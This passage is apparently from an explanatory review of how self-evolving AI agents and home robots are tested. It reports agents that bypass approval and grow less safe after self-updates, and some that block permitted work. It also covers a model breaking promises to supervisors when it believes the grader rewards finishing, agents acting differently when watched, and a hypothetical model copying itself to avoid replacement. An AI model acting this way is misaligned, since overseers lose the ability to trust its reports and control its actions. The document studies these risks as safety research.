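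Shao and colleagues also retested some agents as they changed. Models that trained themselves gradually became less safe over 200 steps, and *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a severe fall in refusals over 500 steps in all three models it tracked. Memory could make an agent less safe suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved stably until a customer gave it a high rating for an unjustified refund. It began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety had collapsed by the test at round 60. Testing at regular intervals can reveal a gradual decline in time to act, but catching a sudden one requires a test after each important update.

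Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about the cause. Seven models gathered notes from benign tasks only, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests than before on each of three benchmarks. In a simulated household, the share carried out rose from 21.2% to 29.0% for GPT-4o and from 30.1% to 39.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

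Longer prompts can distract a model, so Zhao and colleagues also tested replacing the notes with extra instructions of equal length. In the browser tests, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests originally, 51% with its notes and 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the notes caused the increase. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the notes teach an agent how to complete tasks but not when to refuse. Adding notes about refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

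Some of the decline in safety came from greater competence. In 38.9% of the household cases where Claude became unsafe, its notes had mainly helped it format commands correctly, so it could complete harmful tasks it had previously failed to carry out. It had only looked safe before because it was less capable, like the robot that cannot open drawers. The same may be true of some twins in SEABench, which finished barely a third of their tasks.

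### Learning to do the same job more cheaply

*SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests the more basic question of whether the agent learns anything from experience. It uses 92 sequences built from 32 tasks on websites and local computers. In one kind of sequence, the agent does the same task three times and then two variants of it. In another, unrelated tasks come in between. The agents can keep memories and skills, and the study measures their success and the number of tokens they use.

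On the easy repeated tasks, GenericAgent succeeded 95.0% of the time and cut its token use by 68%, from 199,000 on the first attempt to 64,000 on the third. OpenClaw succeeded 96.7% of the time but still used 1.1 million tokens on the third attempt. Success rates alone would not show this difference. Jiang and colleagues use the term "pseudo-evolution" for an agent that keeps succeeding without becoming more efficient, and they apply it to OpenClaw because its typical change in token use was close to zero. But OpenClaw's average token use fell by 41%, compared with 10% for another agent, Codex, so whether the term fits depends on how one summarizes the results across tasks.

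SEA-Eval does not measure safety, which Jiang and colleagues leave to future work. They propose treating a fall in user interventions as a sign that an agent is becoming aligned with its user, though they exclude this measure from their overall scores. The proposal is risky. One agent in SEABench taught itself to assume standard authority whenever a task needed approval, which could save tokens and reduce interventions, and so look like progress on both measures.

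### Recovering after a failure

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how failures persist and how agents recover from them. They had language models repeatedly rewrite programs that control access to accounts, files or tools, often to make the programs cheaper to run. They kept the original program, called the founder, unchanged for comparison.

Suppose an agent checks with a permission service before every action, then optimizes itself to save the answer and check again only when a version number changes. Both versions pass the original tests. Later, the service adds delegated permission, which someone further up the chain can withdraw without changing that number. After such a withdrawal, the optimized version keeps acting without permission, while the original still works correctly because it checks every time.

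After such a change, 22 of the 24 programs optimized by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Those optimized by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to block permitted work instead, while those optimized by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did all the founders. A safety result can therefore stop being valid even when the agent has not changed since the test, because an earlier optimization relied on something that is no longer true.

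Zhang and colleagues then compared ways of choosing which program to run. In 22 of 48 histories, a system that relied on old test scores kept running an unsafe program even though its archive contained a correct one. When the system retested the archive under the new rules and continued from there, all 48 final programs passed the original tests. But on new combinations of events, five were not fully correct, and three of those took unauthorized actions.

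A system can also detect a failure and leave it in place, since many systems keep the current program when they reject every proposed replacement, even if the current program has failed too. In 14 such cases, returning to the founder always restored safety, while keeping the current program never did. The founder was also a better starting point for repairs. Across 42 failed programs, six rounds of editing the current version left 14 unsafe, while editing the founder instead left one. The advantage varied in size between models.

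The programs could be made safe while keeping some of their improvements. With full testing or a return to an earlier version that still passed, they ended up fully correct and cost over 43% less to run on average, not counting testing. These are small programs with exact rules, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the tests judge them correctly. A kitchen robot has no complete table of permissions to test against, and returning it to its factory settings would erase what it had learned about the household.

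| Study | What the agent may change | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Instructions, memory or tools | Harm while handling ordinary requests | Failures in 32% of all attempts, against 24% for twins |
| Shao and colleagues | Weights, memory, tools or workflow | Mostly responses to harmful requests, and insecure tools | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% in one agent with memory |
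| Jiang and colleagues | Memory and skills | Success and token use | Token use fell by 68% in one agent and 10% in another |
| Zhang and colleagues | Programs that check permissions | Unauthorized actions and permitted work | 22 of 24 GPT programs unsafe after a change in the rules |

These percentages are not comparable because they come from different agents, tasks and definitions of failure. But all four studies found that success at a task can hide a property that matters later. The three that measured safety also found that useful updates can make an agent less safe even when no attacker tampers with it, and that it is valuable to compare the agent with a version from before the updates. The decline varied, with some models and some kinds of update doing much better than others.

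### Testing an update before keeping it

An evaluator can run the paired comparison on each proposed update instead of waiting for a decline. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked new skills when the agent wrote them and again when it retrieved them, and harm in a fresh session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. Their setting differs from endogenous misalignment because nine of the 18 learning tasks in each sequence were malicious. Their judging is better supported than SEABench's, with human labels for 450 records.

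A safety check can miss a difference between two updates if it uses too little information. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes two updates that bring an agent to its destination with the same score in the same number of steps, though one route disturbs sushi on a conveyor belt. A checker that receives only the score and the step count must judge both updates the same, whatever its threshold. DoppelVet therefore searches for an alternative with identical scores but visibly different behaviour, runs both from the same starting state, and has a language model compare them. Over ten rounds of updates in small grid worlds, the share of histories in which safety declined fell from 30.39% to 0.43%. Duan and colleagues note that the safer of two updates can still be unsafe.

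*Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a similar gate for Kicker, a personal health assistant. The gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt two deliberately risky changes to the assistant's instructions, although eight of these rejections were for poor usefulness, not safety. In a separate test, a repaired update reduced violations from 9 in 84 runs to none, but so did a handwritten rule about the owner's authority. *Safe Personal RSI* states that the gate gives no statistical guarantee of safety.

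Passing a gate may also be weak evidence of how an agent will behave on later tasks. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, verdicts on proposed updates matched results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. An evaluator should therefore keep the unchanged copy of the agent after adopting an update, and repeat the comparison as new kinds of task arrive.

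## What passed tests say about tasks nobody tried

Suppose a kitchen robot has passed every safety test it was given. Its owner wants to know how likely the robot is to do something harmful on its next job, which may not resemble any of the tests. The owner can use statistics to estimate this fairly precisely for jobs like the ones tested, but needs some further reason to trust the robot on other jobs.

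### How many clean tests are enough?

If a robot fails a fraction *p* of its tasks and the tests are independent, it has a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of passing all *n* of them. Setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

95% upper limit on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a robot passes all of 50 tests, the number of goals in REAL's extrinsic phase, the limit on its failure rate is 5.8%. A robot that failed more often than that would pass all 50 less than one time in 20. For larger numbers of tests, 3/*n* is a good approximation of the limit. The last column of the table assumes that the robot does 20 jobs a day and fails at exactly the limit.

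| Tests, all passed | 95% upper limit | Failures in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | about 1,900 |
| 50 | 5.8% | about 420 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 70 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | about 7 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | fewer than 1 |

Seven failures a year may be fine if a failure means a badly folded towel, but not if it means an unlocked medicine drawer. Lowering the limit to a tenth of its value takes about ten times as many tests.

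A single failure in 50 tests raises the limit to 9.1%. The maker needs about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to establish a limit of 0.1% despite one failure. Most makers would rather repair the robot and start again, which is reasonable if the repair works. But a robot that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. A maker who tried 14 useless repairs, with a full set of tests after each, would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one set without a failure. An evaluator should therefore ask to see all the sets, not just the last.

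The tests also have to be independent. If an evaluator runs 100 trials in each of 30 homes, and the layout of the home largely determines whether the robot fails, the 3,000 trials provide little more information than 30 would. If the robot never fails in any of the 30 homes, the upper limit on the share of homes where it would fail is 9.5%.

### Jobs the test could not have included

The limit covers only tasks drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Let *u* be the limit from the tests, and let *q* be the share of the robot's real jobs that are of a kind the tests could not have included. If the evaluator knows nothing about how the robot handles those jobs, the most they can claim is

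failure rate in use ≤ (1 − *q*)*u* + *q*

With *u* = 0.1% and *q* = 10%, this comes to 10.1%. More tests of the familiar kind would never bring it below 10%. The robot may well do better, but the tests alone can't show it. Nobody knows *q*, and it is likely to grow as the owner thinks of new uses for the robot.

The same gap affects research benchmarks. Vinitsky (2026) argues in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* that every paper proposing a reinforcement learning algorithm makes an implicit claim about generalization, because people care about the benchmark results only if they expect the improvement to transfer to some problem they will specify later. Vinitsky thinks the field has no agreed way to infer that transfer from the results.

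Many safety tests consist of written questions, so they differ from real use in form as well as content. One asks a language model to imagine that it is a babysitter and choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) points out that inferring an agent's behaviour from such answers assumes that the model will behave the same way once it is inside a harness that lets it act, and that its behaviour will carry over from the tested situations to others.

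Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the first assumption with a model that learns it will be replaced the next day. In the questionnaire version, the model reads in a short paragraph that this will happen and that it could copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent at work might instead find the news in one email among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and office gossip. Nobody would ask it anything, so it would have to notice that the email mattered and think of the options itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open. Their argument doesn't apply to a test in which a real robot handles real cartons, but every test with a limited set of tasks relies on the assumption about other situations.

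Tests leave out some situations because including them would be dangerous. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". An evaluator can't put a powerful agent in thousands of these and count the failures, because a single failure might be the disaster the test was meant to prevent. Evidence from safe situations has to carry over to dangerous ones, where the agent has options it never had in the tests.

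### The robot has changed since

The limit also applies only to the agent as it was when tested. The paired runs in SEABench showed that ordinary useful updates can make a learning agent less safe.

Restarting the tests after every update is rarely practical. If the robot does 20 jobs a day, 3,000 tests take 150 days. A robot that updated itself every night would need that much testing before each day of use. Simulators and parallel copies would help, but the tests would still have to include any new jobs the update makes possible.

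An evaluator who knows what an update could have affected can reuse some of the old evidence. For example, if the robot learns a new way to fold towels and a separate controller still limits its grip force, the earlier grip tests probably remain valid. The evaluator has to know how the robot works to judge this, and can't learn that from passed tests alone, however many there are.

Developers face the same problem when they move from one model to the next. According to *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research made evaluations its second priority because they cannot show what the next generation of models will do. Its first priority is now to understand how training produces scheming.

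### When the agent wants to please the grader

Even with a well-chosen set of tasks and an unchanging agent, the limit can mislead if the agent behaves differently when it expects to be graded. Suppose a robot always locks the medicine drawer when it expects a check, but leaves it unlocked 20% of the time otherwise. It could pass 3,000 tests in a row, and the limit of 0.1% would be correct for jobs where it expects a check but far too low for the rest. Drawing the test jobs at random wouldn't help if the robot expected a check on every one.

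In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a tendency that could produce this pattern. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be the program that scores it in training, a test or a monitor. A reward-seeking model looks well aligned until what the grader rewards differs from what the developer wants, so they changed what a model believed about the grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too.

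The researchers first wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as blog posts, memos and training manuals, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The styles differed only in deliberately trivial ways, such as single or double quotation marks. Both copies then did the same programming tasks.

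The test needs users whose preference is the opposite of the grader's. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that others shared it. A model that switched to double quotes because the grader liked them might have thought it was pleasing the user. Having the user prefer single quotes rules out that explanation.

Let *R*₁ be the share of programs with double quotes when the grader prefers them and users don't, and *R*₂ the share when the preferences are reversed. The measure is

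gap = logit(*R*₁) − logit(*R*₂), where logit(*R*) = ln(*R* / (1 − *R*))

A positive gap means the model acts to please the grader. The logit makes it easier to compare common habits with rare ones. To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

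They then applied it to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests training made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, and not just to whatever it read.

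The most worrying result concerned honesty. The table shows how often the model broke a promise to a supervisor when keeping it would have meant giving up on its task.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap is 0.75 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one, which means that believing the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 later on. The late version broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. An evaluator who tested only the version that broke its promise 9% of the time would have thought it fairly honest, but its honesty depended on a belief that another batch of documents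 could reverse.

Reading a model's reasoning would catch only some reward-seeking. In tests for it, two o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30–32% of records but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Current models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested.

These results come from programming tasks and from models without safety training, so they don't show how often a finished product behaves this way. They may not hold for other models either. In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). One course project can't settle the matter, but it suggests that whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking depends on how the model is trained.

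Alexander Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, is more pessimistic and believes that models now generally become reward-seekers. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. An agent can hack its reward without any concept of a grader, as a simulated racing boat did by going round in circles. A model may also decide not to cheat on a programming test because it expects the grader to notice. That model has behaved as intended and would pass a test that counts only cheating, but it might cheat as soon as it thinks nobody will check.

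### Why training on many tasks could make this worse

Reinforcement learning can spread habits that nobody meant to reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Soubki, Tan and Cranmer show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes how this happens. Roughly, a trait becomes more common if answers that display it tend to get higher reward than those that don't, even if the trait didn't cause the higher reward. Their estimates closely matched the changes they observed in language models during training.

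Some of these changes are predictable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasts based on how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. With one constant fitted on a single run, predicted and actual gains in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs. An evaluator could use such forecasts to decide which behaviours to watch, but only for behaviours somebody has already thought to measure.

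Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, training on sufficiently diverse environments can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

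A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model can earn its reward in each environment either with a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader will reward, which I'll call reward-seeking. Each strategy has a score, the natural logarithm of how common it is compared with doing neither. The tricks start at −2 and reward-seeking at −7, so each trick is initially about 150 times as common as reward-seeking in the environment where it works. Training consists of 1,000 steps, divided equally among the environments, and each step adds 0.01 to the score of every strategy that works in that step's environment.

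| Number of environments | Final score of each trick | Final score of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | −1 | 3 |
| 100 | −1.9 | 3 |

With one environment, the trick wins easily. With ten, each trick gets only a tenth of the practice, while reward-seeking gains from every step.

The calculation assumes that reward-seeking transfers perfectly between environments and that tricks don't transfer at all, which exaggerates the contrast. It also leaves out a better alternative, a sincere habit of doing what the user wants. That habit would work in every environment too, so varied training should also strengthen it. But reward-seeking earns more in environments where the grader makes mistakes. Which habit ends up stronger therefore depends on how common each one is at the start and how often the grader's scores conflict with what the user wants.

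Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* supports this more cautious view. It describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and states that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It also mentions training techniques that could help well-aligned motives compete.

This matters for agents with unknown tasks because the obvious way to prepare them is varied training, like the training DeepMind gave AdA. If the hypothesis is right, the variety that helps an agent with new jobs could also teach it to look for the grader in each one, and adding more kinds of test would not necessarily reveal this. A robot that learns purely from curiosity is less likely to learn this, since nobody grades its exploration. Language models that learn from automatic graders across thousands of tasks are a greater concern, and engineers have started to use such models to direct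 kitchen robots.

### When is misalignment acceptable?

Even if no set of tests can rule out misbehaviour on future jobs, people still have to decide whether to let robots capable of open-ended learning into their homes. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* that developers of these robots should not only try to maximize alignment but also ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable.

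They consider full alignment impossible, in theory as well as in practice. One way to achieve it would be to build a robot that is itself a moral agent. Nobody knows how to do that, it might require something like consciousness, and an autonomous moral agent could still arrive at values different from ours. The other way is to give the robot a set of human values, which raises four difficulties:

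- Somebody has to choose the values, and they can't consult everyone.
- A short list of values leaves a lot open to interpretation, while a long one will contain conflicts.
- People's values change over time.
- Engineers may be unable to encode the values with all their exceptions and background assumptions.

These are good reasons to expect some misalignment incidents, but they don't prove that full alignment is impossible for every robot, particularly one with a narrow job. The argument for a new approach doesn't depend on such proof, because an owner has to plan for incidents as long as nobody can rule them out.

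Van Lier and colleagues compare the situation to a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer limits the height, softens the ground and removes sharp edges. Residual risk is the potential for harm that remains after people have taken precautions. Van Lier and colleagues consider it acceptable only if it meets three conditions.

The harm the robot can do must have credible limits. The assessment covers how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether small risks could add up. Frequent failures may be tolerable if they are easy to repair, but a catastrophic failure may be unacceptable even when it is very unlikely.

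Whether a risk is justified depends partly on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get compensation. Even a small risk can be unfair if it falls entirely on, for example, care home staff who had no say in buying the robot. Widespread use of a product doesn't establish that its risks are justified, because people may lack information or alternatives.

A judgement about a robot is open to revision because it can become out of date. In the same way, playground equipment that was once safe now sometimes burns children because summers have become hotter.

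To meet these conditions, they propose introducing robots in four stages. In the first, developers make the robot reliable and ensure that its appearance does not mislead people about its abilities, for instance by removing eyes that cannot see. Next, a group of experts on the robot's intended setting lists what could go wrong there. They may approve the robot, reject it, or require changes to the robot or its surroundings.

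The robot then works in an organization such as a museum or hospital, where several people supervise it and gradually extend its role. They phase out unwanted behaviour and draw up an authorized envelope, the range of behaviours the robot may learn. Only then can private owners have such a robot. Van Lier and colleagues model private ownership on the rules for keeping animals. Some robots would require a licence, insurance would compensate victims, and a team could remove a dangerous robot from a home.

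### Can anyone limit a risk they haven't thought of?

The proposal requires credible limits on the remaining risk, but it also assumes that nobody knows what these robots will learn or how people will use them. If so, it is hard to see how an expert group could show that the risk is limited. The group can assess the risks on its list, but the ones that worry an owner most may not be on it.

Van Lier and colleagues only partly answer this. They accept that the experts will miss some incidents, but expect experts and developers together to produce a "relatively exhaustive list". They say developers should disclose what they don't know and make up for it with more testing, narrower operating conditions or stronger safeguards. If developers still can't credibly limit the risk, they should not deploy the robot. This position is consistent, but applied strictly it could rule out most of the robots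 the proposal is meant for.

Their comparison with animals suggests a more promising reply. Nobody can list everything a dog might do, but its owner knows that it can't open a locked gate or drive a car. People can live with unpredictable animals because the animals' bodies, past learning and surroundings limit what they can do. The same is true of a robot whose motors are too weak to injure anyone or whose arm can't reach the medicine cupboard. Such limits cover tasks that nobody has tried, which no number of passed tests can do, and they hold even if the robot tries to fool its evaluator.

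Physical restrictions work best against physical harm. They do little to stop a robot from revealing an owner's bank details or giving bad advice about pills. They can also prevent less physical harm than they seem to, because a robot with a weak arm could still turn on a gas tap.

The authorized envelope is harder to defend, because harmless skills can be dangerous in combination. Supervisors in a museum might reasonably allow a robot to learn to open drawers and hand people things they ask for. In a home, the robot could use both skills to get medicine from a drawer and give it to a child who asks for it. Van Lier and colleagues also don't explain how engineers would stop a robot from learning skills outside the envelope, or how a robot restricted to it could keep learning the unanticipated skills that make it useful.

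The gradual introduction does help with the statistics. Ten robots each doing 20 jobs a day in a museum will do 6,000 jobs in a month. If none goes wrong, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate in that museum is 0.05%, as long as the robots did not change much during the month and the jobs were fairly independent. The supervisors have also seen real jobs instead of ones an evaluator invented. But moving from the museum to a family home changes the tasks again, and the home has fewer supervisors to notice a mistake.

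### What official rules require

Van Lier and colleagues take the idea of residual risk from existing rules. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 by the US standards institute NIST, calls on organizations to document and monitor residual risk and compare it with a stated tolerance. It leaves them, their communities and regulators to choose the tolerance. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act goes further by requiring providers of systems it classifies as high-risk to judge that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, are acceptable under intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. But the Act does not fully settle what makes a risk acceptable.

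The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against measures and thresholds that they have set in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. A provider can do this for a robot that sorts parcels, but has little basis for choosing the thresholds for one whose purpose is to learn whatever its owner needs.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a commitment to open-ended testing. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to make such testing part of their evaluations, to look for unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's capabilities and emergent properties. The chapter applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models, those that could pose large-scale risks. It covers the model inside a kitchen robot if that model is advanced enough and its developer has signed, but not the robot as a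 whole.

Both documents deal with changes after release. Under the code, developers must update their risk assessment when they have reason to think a change has seriously undermined it, for example because further training or new tools have altered what the model can do. For their most capable models, they must generally report an update at least every six months. These provisions work better for a company that releases new versions of a model than for thousands of robots that each learn something different at home.

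Under the Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that the system meets the legal requirements. For systems that continue to learn after sale, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it in the original assessment. A provider can do this for a robot that will adjust its grip to new kinds of fruit. The exception does not cover skills that nobody foresaw, so the provider would have to work out whether each new skill affects the robot's compliance or changes its intended purpose.
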